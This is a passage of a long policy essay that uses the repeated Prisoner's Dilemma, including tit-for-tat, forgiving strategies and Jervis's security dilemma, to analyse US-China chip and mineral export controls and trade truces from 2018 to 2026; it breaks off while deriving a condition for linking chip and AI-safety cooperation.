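Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He wanted to know which strategy does well when nobody knows what the others will play. Each of the 14 entries played all the others, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score.

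Tit-for-tat also won a second tournament, which had 63 programs. This time the players did not know how long a match would last. If both players know which round is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so both should defect. Since both will defect in the last round anyway, neither can be punished for defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Axelrod drew the match lengths as if each round had a 0.346% chance of being the last, which corresponds to a w of about 0.997, far above 2/3.

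Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, since it never defects more often than the other side. It won on average score because so many of its matches settled into cooperation. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) explains that the program never defected first, retaliated at once, forgave at once, did not try to beat its partner, and was easy to understand.

Later work has made tit-for-tat's victory look less secure. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the original programs from that tournament against each other 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which resembles tit-for-tat but also tries to end cycles of retaliation, came first in 31%, so with different random numbers Borufsen might have won in 1980. The original entrants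 also happened to suit tit-for-tat. When the researchers added every other strategy they had, no original entry, including tit-for-tat, placed higher than 16th, according to *A new preprint* (2025), a co-author's summary. Almost all of the top fifteen had been trained by trial and error on a computer.

For two governments, the tournaments are weaker evidence than the condition on w, because a tournament ranks strategies by how well they do against many opponents, while Washington faces one opponent it has known for decades.

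### What one mistake does

Tit-for-tat works badly when a player does not know what the other has just done. Axelrod's programs always had this information, but governments often do not. In the table below, both players use tit-for-tat and B makes a single error, in round 1.

| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | B misreads A's move as a defection |
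| 2 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | B punishes A; A copies B's cooperation |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | A punishes B; B copies A's cooperation |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | As in round 2 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 | As in round 3 |

The feud continues until someone makes another error. While it lasts, each player averages 2.5 points and can truthfully say that it only responded to the other's defections.

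A second error is equally likely to turn a cooperative move into a defection, after which both sides keep defecting, or a defection into cooperation, after which both sides cooperate again. From mutual defection, any single error returns them to the alternating feud. Over a long game, the pair therefore spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual defection, for an average of ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points. Two players choosing their moves by coin toss would average the same. A lower error rate only delays this decline. With a 1% chance of error on each move, the first error comes after about fifty rounds on average. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates this way at any level of noise, however small.

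Tit-for-tat still does poorly against itself when players take turns, as governments usually do. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* simulated players who moved in turn and sometimes made mistakes. Each player earned 104.5 points when both used tit-for-tat, 174.8 when both used a strategy that retaliates once and then offers cooperation again, and 190 when both used unconditional cooperation.

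Tit-for-tat has a further problem, even without errors. Suppose A has just defected, and B knows that A will copy whatever B does next. If B punishes A, the two start taking turns defecting. If B cooperates instead, both go back to earning 3 points a round. Cooperating is better for B whenever w is above 2/3, which is also when tit-for-tat deters A from defecting in the first place. So if the future matters enough for the threat to work, B would rather not carry it out, and A may guess this.

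### Forgiveness, contrition and first steps

One remedy is to forgive some defections at random, a strategy game theorists call generous tit-for-tat. To find how often B can safely forgive, suppose B overlooks each defection with probability q, in a game so long that only the average score per round matters. If A always defects, A gets 5 points when B forgives and 1 when B retaliates, for an average of 5q + (1 − q). This is no more than the 3 points per round A would get by cooperating, as long as q is at most 1/2. If A alternates between defecting and cooperating, A gets 5 points in each round of defection, because B is responding to A's cooperation in the previous round. In the next round, A cooperates and gets 3 points if B forgives and 0 if B retaliates. The average over the two rounds is (5 + 3q)/2, which is no more than 3 as long as q is at most 1/3.

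B can therefore forgive up to one defection in three without making exploitation worthwhile. For other payoffs, the limit is the smaller of (R − P)/(T − P) and 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). Between two generous players, a misread move leads on average to two acts of retaliation before one of them forgives. With errors on 1% of moves, they average about 2.97 points per round, compared with 2.25 for two strict tit-for-tat players.

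The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund found the same figure by simulating a population in which successful strategies spread and all players make mistakes. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the simulation with 121 strategies. Strategies that nearly always defect led at first. By the 250th generation, a near-copy of tit-for-tat had eliminated them. It then gave way to more and more forgiving strategies, ending with one that forgives 30% of defections. Nowak and Sigmund called tit-for-tat "the pivot, rather than the aim" of the process. But the forgiving strategy survived the early phase only because the simulation lets a strategy recover after shrinking to less than a trillionth of its starting share. When Grim put the players on a grid, where each met only its neighbours, the best rate of forgiveness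 seemed to be two thirds. The highest safe rate against a single calculating opponent is one third, and that case is closer to the position of two governments.

In experiments, people who know that moves can go wrong are much more likely to overlook a first defection than people playing games without errors.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, if player A defects by accident, A accepts player B's retaliation without hitting back, and cooperation resumes after one punishment. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found generosity highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors, and contrition even more effective against players who had. Contrition also makes it worthwhile for B to punish A's defection, because A will not punish B in return.

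But it depends on both sides agreeing about what happened. In the table above, A did nothing wrong, so it has nothing to be contrite about, while B believes the retaliation was deserved. Disputes over export controls often follow this pattern. For example, Beijing objected that the November rule on remote access went against what the two sides had agreed. If Washington does not think it has defected, it will see a Chinese countermeasure as the first defection.

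None of these strategies offers a quick way out once both sides are defecting, and two strict tit-for-tat players would keep defecting forever. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out in 1962, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a series of small concessions in advance and carries them out on schedule, whether or not the rival responds at once. It invites the rival to do something similar, without specifying what. It keeps enough strength to defend itself, answers any attempt at exploitation with a measured response, and makes larger concessions if the rival reciprocates. Announcing the plan makes the rival less likely to mistake a concession for weakness or an accident. The drawback is that the government must tolerate several unanswered concessions, which its domestic opponents will hold against it.

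### How well the game fits export controls

The condition on w has to hold for each player separately, using that player's own payoffs, which are probably far from equal. Rapoport and Albert Chammah had people play seven versions of the game with different payoffs, and the share of cooperative choices ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%, according to *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* It was lowest with payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50. With those payoffs, w must be at least 49/51, so the players would have to expect about 25 rounds instead of three. A sudden stop in rare earth magnet exports somewhat resembles this version, since the side that goes on cooperating can lose factory output within a few weeks.

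Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that cooperation is most likely when a state can withstand being cheated for a while but would lose a lot if relations collapsed. A state that can survive the other side's defection can wait and see, while one that cannot must act at the first ambiguous sign. But a state that would hardly suffer from lasting mutual defection leaves others "few hostages for its good behavior". By this reasoning, a stockpile of magnets gives Washington a few months to find out what Beijing intends, while leaving it dependent in the long run. A complete domestic supply removes that dependence, and with it one reason to keep a bargain.

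If self-sufficiency raises a player's payoff from mutual defection from 1 to 2.5, the weight that player must place on the future for cooperation to hold rises from 2/3 to 0.8. If it raises the payoff to 3, nothing in the game deters that player from defecting. Both governments are spending heavily on self-sufficiency, and each knows that its own controls will lose their force as the other succeeds. In the model, this reduces the weight on future payoffs and gives each side a reason to use a control while it still hurts. Political calendars also reduce that weight because, as Jervis observes, leaders cannot bind their successors.

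A round of the Prisoner's Dilemma also changes only the players' scores, whereas some moves in a technology dispute are permanent. Revoking an export licence does not bring back chips already shipped, and a Chinese chip factory built in answer to American controls will still be there after Washington lifts them. Retaliation therefore does harm beyond the rounds in which it occurs. Cooperation can be made safer by breaking a large deal into small ones, so that neither side can gain much from a single betrayal, an idea Jervis takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Short suspensions of controls, renewed if all goes well, work this way, as does selling chips in limited batches.

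The game has only two moves, but governments have to judge how large a response matches the offence, and they feel their own losses more keenly than their rival's. A dispute doubles in size after four responses if each is 20% larger than the one before, and dies out if each is 20% smaller. Axelrod suggested for this reason that a response nine-tenths the size of the offence might be better than an equal one.

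The assumption that each country is a single player is also doubtful. In January 2026, Beijing could have read American policy as cooperative because of the looser rules on H200 chips, or as hostile because of the push in Congress against remote access. Agencies act on their own timetables, and a president who did not intend a provocation may still have to defend it in public, which makes contrition rare. Smuggling can also make a government that enforces its rules badly look as if it is breaking its word.

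Domestic industries change the payoffs. Jervis argues that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex gives a state reasons to want arms for their own sake. Similarly, chipmakers in China and magnet makers in the United States benefit when trade stops, because they no longer have to compete with their strongest foreign rivals. Nvidia has the opposite interest. If the companies that profit from restrictions have more influence, policymakers have less to lose from mutual defection.

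### When a lead is worth having for itself

The most serious doubt about the model concerns what the players want. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma care only about their own points, but a government in a race cares about the difference between its score and its rival's. Suppose each player subtracts a fraction, k, of the other's score from its own. With k at one half, the payoffs become 5, 1.5, 0.5 and −2.5, and the required weight on the future rises from 2/3 to 7/8. As k approaches 1, the required weight also approaches 1, which no real player reaches. If k exceeds 1, each side prefers mutual restriction to mutual openness, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bessent's wish to keep American laboratories ahead suggests that k is well above zero in Washington, though nobody can measure it.

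Much therefore depends on how each government ranks the four outcomes. International relations scholars distinguish at least four games that can look alike to outside observers.

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Effect of a threat to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Exploit, cooperate together, defect together, be exploited | Can sustain cooperation if the future matters enough |
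| Stag Hunt | Cooperate together, exploit, defect together, be exploited | Hardly needed; may frighten a willing partner into defecting |
| Chicken | Exploit, cooperate together, be exploited, defect together | Works for the side that seems readier to go through with it |
| Deadlock | Exploit, defect together, cooperate together, be exploited | None; both sides already prefer the feud |

The pressure that mineral controls put on Washington in the 2025 trade war looks more like Chicken than like the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a long stoppage was worse for American manufacturers than giving way. Jervis adds that large gains from cooperation can invite the same tactic, since the side with the more credible threat to end the relationship can demand a bigger share. A warm relationship does not prevent this, and fear of it can make governments wary of depending on each other.

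Jervis's main subject is how states misjudge each other's ranking of outcomes. In the security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. A government that overlooks this assumes its rival knows its intentions are defensive, and so takes any protest as proof that the rival's intentions are hostile. In 1949, at a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning an attack had cause to fear the treaty. Two states that want only to keep what they have can end up in a dangerous feud this way, which Jervis elsewhere called the spiral model. In his deterrence model, the rival does want more, and concessions encourage it. British leaders in the 1930s, worried about repeating the spiral they thought had led to the First World War, conciliated Hitler as if he were acting defensively out of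 fear.

Retaliation thus worsens a spiral of mutual fear but stops an aggressor who would otherwise go further, and the dispute over chip controls is largely about which of these describes China. The exchange of restrictions cannot settle this, because a frightened China and an ambitious one would both answer a chip rule with a mineral rule. Beijing has the same difficulty judging Washington. A concession would be more informative if a government bent on supremacy would not make it. Jervis also points to inspection, which cannot guarantee good intentions but can warn of bad ones.

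Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared three ways of slowing an arms race: unilateral action, tacit bargaining through each side's moves, and negotiation. They examined how each fares under different preferences and kinds of uncertainty. The best approach depends on how the rivals rank the possible outcomes. Unilateral restraint may be enough in a Stag Hunt, where the rival only needs reassurance, but it invites exploitation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Tit-for-tat with export controls is tacit bargaining, which suffers most from misread moves. Negotiation can reduce misreading because the parties can agree on what counts as a breach, but it can do little about Deadlock until one side's preferences change.

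### Whether states actually reciprocate

Game theory can show what a calculating government would do, but governments may act out of habit instead. In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, Goldstein and Freeman (1991) set out three rival accounts of how great powers behave. Under bureaucratic routine, a country's conduct depends mostly on its own past conduct. Under reciprocity, it follows the other side's recent conduct. Under rational expectations, it forecasts what the other side will do and acts on the forecast. Goldstein and Freeman faulted earlier studies for measurement errors and for leaving out China. If Washington and Moscow both react to something Beijing has done, a study of those two alone may wrongly find reciprocity between them.

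Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* examines relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. It finds that the three powers did practise reciprocity and that it was effective in getting cooperation. The data were events such as visits, threats, agreements and troop movements, which researchers had taken from news reports and scored from hostile to friendly. The analysis used vector autoregression, which relates each country's conduct towards each of the others to the past conduct of all three. This method can estimate how a friendly or hostile act by one country affects later conduct among them. The book also notes that game theorists, psychologists and statisticians had all arrived at the same advice, which is to make cooperative moves first and then answer in kind.

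This is good evidence that great powers with nuclear weapons and hostile ideologies can respond to each other's conduct, and it counts against the view that gestures are wasted on a rival. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because an act that a threat prevented never appears in the news. The scores also put trade, military and diplomatic events on a single scale, so they can show that governments answered hostility with hostility, but not whether a government answered a trade restriction with another one or by cancelling a meeting on arms.

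## The sequence of restrictions and counter-restrictions, 2018-2026

The table below pairs the main restrictions with the replies to them, using dates to show roughly which measures were responses to which. Goldstein and Freeman's event scores end in 1989 and cannot show this. The table counts the days between the two announcements. "Larger" and "smaller" compare how many goods, companies and countries the two measures affect, because estimates of the actual damage exist for only a few measures.

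| Move | Reply | Days | Reply compared with move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2018: US puts a 25% tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods | 6 July: China does the same to $34 billion of American goods | 0 | In kind, equal |
| 15 May 2019: US announces that Huawei will go on the Entity List | 31 May: China announces a blacklist of its own, with no names on it | 16 | In kind, smaller |
| 7 October 2022: US imposes the chip controls | 12 December: China complains to the World Trade Organization | 66 | Not in kind, smaller |
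| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands limits exports of chip-making machines | 3 July: China announces licences for gallium and germanium | 3 | In kind, but aimed at all countries |
| 17 October 2023: US tightens the chip controls | 20 October: China announces licences for graphite | 3 | In kind, smaller |
| 2 December 2024: US restricts high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 more entities | 3 December: China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 1 | In kind, about equal |
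| 2 April 2025: US announces a 34% tariff | 4 April: China announces a 34% tariff and licences for seven rare earths | 2 | In kind, larger |
| 9 April 2025: US raises the tariff to 125% | 11 April: China raises its tariff to 125% | 2 | In kind, equal |
| 29 September 2025: US extends the Entity List to affiliates | 9 October: China announces rare earth rules with worldwide reach | 10 | In kind, larger |
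| 9 October 2025: the same rare earth rules | 10 October: Trump threatens a further 100% tariff and software controls | 1 | Larger, but only a threat |
| June 2026: Pentagon labels leading Chinese firms military-linked | 22 June: China blacklists 10 American firms and bars 46 from state purchasing | Within weeks | In kind, larger |
| 16 November 2026: US files the rule on remote access to chips | 17 November: China threatens countermeasures | 1 | Only a threat so far |

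Pairing the measures involves some guesswork. China announced its July 2023 licensing requirements three days after the Dutch rule and three days before US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen arrived in Beijing, but did not present them as a reply to anyone. Its antimony licensing requirements, announced in August 2024, did not closely follow any obvious American move. The table omits American rules that drew only protests, such as the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

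### Slow replies become fast ones

The trade war began in July 2018, when the United States and China each imposed tariffs on $34 billion of the other's goods. Each added tariffs on another $16 billion in August. In September the United States taxed $200 billion more, but China responded with tariffs on only $60 billion because it bought far less from the United States than it sold there. China would soon run out of American imports to tax, which is one reason it later restricted exports of materials that American factories needed.

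China took longer to learn how to answer export controls. Sixteen days after the Huawei announcement, its Commerce Ministry promised an Unreliable Entity List. The ministry named no companies to the list until February 2023, when it added the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, citing weapons sales to Taiwan. China answered the October 2022 chip controls with a legal complaint. It may have replied more harshly in May 2023, 226 days after the controls, when its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying the American company Micron's memory chips. The regulator cited cybersecurity, so calling the ban retaliation is an inference.

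By December 2024, Beijing needed only one day to answer new US restrictions with a ban on mineral exports to the United States. It had spent the preceding years writing the export control rules it had lacked. Its Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and detailed rules on dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, took effect on 1 December 2024, two days before the mineral ban. In the ban, the ministry also threatened legal action against anyone in any country who passed the materials on to American buyers. China's slow, mild replies before 2023 are therefore poor evidence that it was forgiving, since it may have had few means to retaliate.

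### Two truces in the spring of 2025

In April 2025 the United States and China raised their tariffs on each other from 34% to 125% in nine days. The first US tariff was part of Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries, and China matched each increase that followed. On 11 April Beijing said it would ignore any further US increase, since American goods could no longer sell in China at that rate.

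In Geneva on 12 May, both sides cut their new tariffs by 115 percentage points, leaving 10 points in force and another 24 on hold for 90 days. Within three weeks each government was accusing the other of breaking the deal. Washington believed China had promised to resume rare earth exports, but saw few licences being issued. Beijing objected to US guidance, issued the day after the Geneva announcement, warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export rules. In late May Washington halted sales of chip-design software to China.

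This resembles what happens when two tit-for-tat players disagree about a single move, and each can point to an earlier breach. Negotiators in London ended the dispute on 10 June by agreeing that China would issue rare earth licences and the United States would lift its new restrictions on software, jet engine parts and ethane. The software companies were selling in China again by early July.

### Escalation and suspension in autumn 2025

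The affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 brought thousands of Chinese subsidiaries under the Entity List at once. Negotiators had met in Madrid two weeks earlier, and Beijing complained that Washington had announced one restriction after another since then. Trump treated China's rare earth rules of 9 October as a hostile act that came without warning. He gave China until 1 November before the extra tariff and the software controls took effect. On 14 October both countries began charging fees on each other's ships.

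Negotiators then agreed on a framework in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, 31 days after the affiliates rule. Washington suspended the affiliates rule and its port fees for a year, halved its 20% fentanyl tariff, and dropped the 100% tariff. Beijing suspended the October rules and its own port fees, also for a year. Most of the suspensions took effect on 10 November.

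Both governments could stop escalating more easily because they could withdraw their biggest threats before suffering the consequences. Trump's tariff had not begun, and the most sweeping Chinese rule was not due to take full effect until 1 December. But Washington also gave up the affiliates rule, which was already in force, whereas Beijing had only announced most of the rules it gave up. China's October response therefore looks like a success, and Chinese officials probably concluded from it that a larger response works better than an equal one.

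In November 2025, as part of the truce, China also suspended its December 2024 mineral ban, although the American chip rule that had provoked the ban remained in force. If Beijing had been matching Washington measure for measure, it would have kept the ban for as long as Washington kept the rule. It seems instead to have suspended the ban in exchange for relief on other issues, namely tariffs and the affiliates rule.

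The United States and China stopped copying each other's restrictions when the next step was about to hurt both of them badly, as players do in the game of Chicken. Strict tit-for-tat players would have continued through November.

### The truce in 2026

The truce did not prevent new restrictions. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, describes the most serious exchange, which came a month after Trump and Xi reaffirmed the truce in Beijing. China barred 46 American firms from state purchasing, which roughly mirrored the Pentagon's list, whose main effect is to keep the named companies out of Pentagon contracts. China went further with ten others, blacklisting them so that exporters cannot send them any dual-use goods and no one abroad may pass on Chinese ones. Two of the ten were MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, on which Washington is relying to replace Chinese magnets. Xu (2026),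 in *China vows to pursue US tariff cuts while decrying 'malicious' trade acts*, reports that China's Commerce Ministry defended these measures the same week and said it would seek tariff cuts.

A month later, Beijing reacted differently when Washington imposed new tariffs under Section 301, the US law against unfair foreign trade practices. China condemned the tariffs but held off on retaliating, Xu (2026) reported in late July in *China condemns US over new Section 301 tariffs*.

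The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and announced a two-month extension, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal" and that China was keeping its promise to buy American soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. Li's *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry listed the extension among ten results of the talks, along with the AI dialogue and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way. Beijing said the extra time created room to negotiate, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

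The renewals matched closely. After a video call between the negotiators on 6 November, Washington kept measures including the affiliates rule and the port fees on hold, and Beijing kept measures including tariffs, port fees and restrictions on 27 American entities on hold (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). BIS filed the rule on remote access seven days after the Chinese announcements.

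China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day but did not impose them. On 24 November it announced that the suspension of the December 2024 mineral ban, due to end three days later, would continue.

The ministry's notice, dated 23 November, suspended the ban from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the same dates. The Straits Times incorrectly described the extension as bringing the minerals into line with the rest of the truce, which ends on 10 January 2027. The 17-day gap is probably not a signal, because the earlier suspensions had the same gap. Most of them ended on 10 November and the one for these minerals on 27 November, and the ministry seems to have added two months to each.

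Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, stressed that the extension left China's other mineral controls in place, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### The Nvidia affair

The November rule came during a scandal that had little to do with Chinese trade policy. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a Chinese executive, Alice Huang, was passing information to Beijing. She had links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China, and had socialised with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. According to the timeline in The New Indian Express' *AI and spies* (2026), Jensen Huang acknowledged an extramarital affair on 9 November and resigned three days later. China's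 Foreign Ministry called the spying claim a baseless smear, and Beijing accused Washington of using it as a pretext for a technological "blockade".

Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang after eleven days. On 22 November Trump publicly urged the company to take him back, and the next day the board voted unanimously to do so after hearing from senior officials (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on the same day as the vote.

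Members of Congress from both parties objected to Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). They pressed for the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop legally exported chips from being diverted to China. Betz reported in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (2026) that by 1 December Huang was facing questions from Congress about the affair and export controls.

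The scandal probably influenced the timing of the remote access rule more than its content. The rule was filed only 18 days after the newspaper report, a short time to write a rule of that length, and Morrison Foerster noted that lawyers had generally expected some of its provisions. But the affair had intensified an old argument in Washington over selling advanced chips to China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections also strengthened the hawks.

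Between 16 and 23 November the US government tightened the chip controls, agreed on AI guardrails at a summit and blacklisted a major buyer of Nvidia chips, while its president campaigned for the return of the best-known American advocate of chip sales to China. This mix of cooperative and hostile moves made American intentions hard to read from Beijing, a problem game theorists call noise. The governments also disagree about what came before that week. If the spying allegation is true, Washington can regard a tougher chip policy as a response to something China did, but if it is false, the policy was unprovoked.

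### Why Beijing held back

Chinese officials and state media present the extension as generosity. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's academy, who saw "continued goodwill and flexibility" in it. He told The Straits Times that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington made up its mind, which is the reasoning behind generous tit-for-tat.

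That explanation fits this rule poorly, though. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, so Beijing could hardly take it for the work of one agency acting alone. Zhou also works for the ministry whose delay he was explaining, and he added that China still had "many options".

Another explanation is that Beijing is waiting for a better moment. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks that Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce without accepting the new rule. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm, since the Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027 and a purge of senior officials is under way. Waiting gives both Chinese chipmakers and American magnet makers time to expand, so it strengthens China's position only if Chinese firms replace American chips faster than American firms replace Chinese magnets.

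The last interpretation is that the leaders' relationship mattered most. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, called Huang's return "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believes in selling them technology. He thought Beijing had probably already planned the extension but might have announced it several days early as a message to Trump. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines ordered 50 Boeing jets, helping to meet a pledge from the May summit. There is a precedent from May 2018, when Trump moved to lift a crippling ban on American sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, saying he was working with Xi to get it back into business.

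The dates give this reading little support. The ministry's notice is dated 23 November, and news of Huang's reinstatement broke late that evening, Beijing time, so the extension was almost certainly not a reward for the reinstatement. The announcement was also not very early, coming four days before the new suspension began, compared with one day for the announcements of 9 November.

The most likely explanation seems to be that Beijing was waiting for a better moment. The main evidence is that it renewed for only two months and never withdrew its threat. That evidence is thin, since every other extension in the truce also lasted two months. A clearer test will come if BIS refuses licences to data centres that Chinese companies depend on. If Beijing was forgiving a mistake, it would have little reason to do so again after Washington had confirmed it.

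### How well the record fits tit-for-tat

A tit-for-tat player never defects first, but Washington moved first in most rows of the table. American officials would start the sequence earlier, with the theft of trade secrets and forced technology transfers that served as grounds for the 2018 tariffs. But BIS issued the chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 on its own timetable, as it found and closed gaps such as Nvidia's redesigned chips, rather than in response to a new Chinese restriction each time. In Goldstein and Freeman's terms, American conduct looks more like bureaucratic routine and Chinese conduct more like reciprocity.

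Economists have measured whether retaliation is proportionate mainly for tariffs, which have a rate and apply to a measurable value of trade. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics has tracked average tariffs since 2018. By early 2020, the average American tariff on Chinese goods had risen from about 3% to 19%, and the average Chinese tariff on American goods from about 8% to 21%. These increases of 16 and 13 points were roughly proportionate, though the American tariffs covered far more trade.

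In *Tariffs and Politics* (2021), Thiemo Fetzer and Carlo Schwarz looked instead at which goods the replies hit, comparing the real packages of retaliation with simulated alternatives. China had put great weight on hurting areas that supported Trump, while the European Union hurt those areas and also limited the damage to itself. A reply of equal size can therefore still be designed to put pressure on the people who made the decision. China's choice of MP Materials in June 2026 follows the same logic.

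No such index exists for the export controls in the table, but the trend is fairly clear. China's replies were smaller than the American moves until 2023, about equal in December 2024, and larger in October 2025 and June 2026. Tit-for-tat would have kept the replies level, and Axelrod's suggestion of answering with nine-tenths of the offence would have made them shrink.

Both governments stopped escalating when the other did in Geneva, London and Busan, and again in the matching renewals of November 2026. Each time, negotiators had to agree on the exchange first. Neither side ended a round by halting on its own and waiting for the other to follow, as two tit-for-tat players could.

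It is harder to judge whether China forgives. Since Busan it has faced at least four American measures or proposals: the Pentagon's list, the July tariffs, the remote access rule, and another set of tariffs proposed on 25 November. It has retaliated against one. With the usual payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who overlooks more than one defection in three invites exploitation, and China has so far overlooked three in four. But the latest tariffs are only a proposal and the remote access rule has barely begun to operate, so China may have really forgiven as few as one defection.

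### What runs out in January 2027

Unless the governments renew them, these suspensions and exemptions end within three weeks of one another.

| Government | What is on hold, or exempt | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping | 9 January, one minute before midnight in Washington |
| United States | Affiliates rule | 10 January |
| United States | 178 exemptions from existing Section 301 tariffs | 10 January |
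| China | Additional 24% tariff on American goods | 10 January |
| China | Port fees on US-linked ships | 10 January |
| China | Restrictions on 16 American entities under export controls and 11 on the Unreliable Entity List | 10 January |
| China | October 2025 rules on rare earths, industrial diamonds and battery technology | 10 January |
| China | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, with stricter checks on graphite | 27 January |

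The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) only stays the affiliates rule, so the rule would come back automatically when the stay ends. The table omits the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. According to Ma, China's tariff commission noted that those tariffs had been ruled invalid and that Washington planned to replace them under Section 301. The commission added that it would adjust China's own tariffs depending on what Washington did.

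That replacement had begun by early December. On 25 November, the United States proposed tariffs on 14 economies accused of excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20% rate for China. The next day the ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, condemned the proposal and reserved the right to respond, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026). He also noted that Washington had exempted the goods in the $30 billion tariff plan, and asked it to implement that plan soon. People familiar with the proposal told The Straits Times that the total rate would stay within the level agreed with China, which may explain the spokesperson's restrained tone. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expects to finish the investigation by the end of the year.

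In late November negotiators were still discussing a longer truce, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Beijing had not announced a countermeasure to the remote access rule, and Zhou said its response would depend on how much the rule harmed Chinese companies. Existing data centres have until 17 February to obtain licences, so Beijing must decide on the minerals three weeks before it can see the rule's full effect.

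## How a trade dispute can reach a safety channel

China has so far answered American restrictions almost entirely with economic or legal measures. It could also respond to the remote access rule outside trade, for instance by calling off a round of the AI talks. Scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether linking separate issues in this way helps governments cooperate.

### Linkage as leverage and as exchange

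Governments often link one issue to another to gain leverage. Around 1970, Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger tied the return of American-occupied Okinawa to limits on Japanese textile exports, and Japan gave way. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that in most well-known cases, a country likewise used its strength on one issue to get more on another. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they proposed using linkage for mutual gain. If one government cares most about the first issue and its rival about the second, a deal covering both can leave each better off, even when no deal on either issue alone would.

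The negotiation scholar James Sebenius developed the idea of issue linkage in 1983. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) credits his and other early work with pioneering the approach, and notes that this work also stressed that every added issue makes an agreement harder to negotiate.

### Two games joined

Even if great powers reach a deal, no court will enforce it. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied a similar problem among firms that compete in several markets. Such firms can sometimes keep prices high where firms that meet in only one market could not, because a firm that undercuts its rival in one market can expect retaliation in all of them. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, applied the same reasoning to governments.

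Suppose two governments face one Prisoner's Dilemma over safety and another over chips. On safety, cooperating could mean reporting AI accidents honestly, and defecting could mean hiding them. On chips, cooperating means adding no new controls. A government's temptation is what it gains in one round by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating too (T − R). Its gain from cooperation is how much more it gets per round from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection (R − P).

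If one defection ends cooperation for good, the defector collects the temptation once and loses the gain in every later round. With a weight of w on the next round, the later losses are worth the gain times w + w² + w³ + …, which equals w/(1 − w). Cooperation therefore holds if

temptation ≤ w/(1 − w) × gain.

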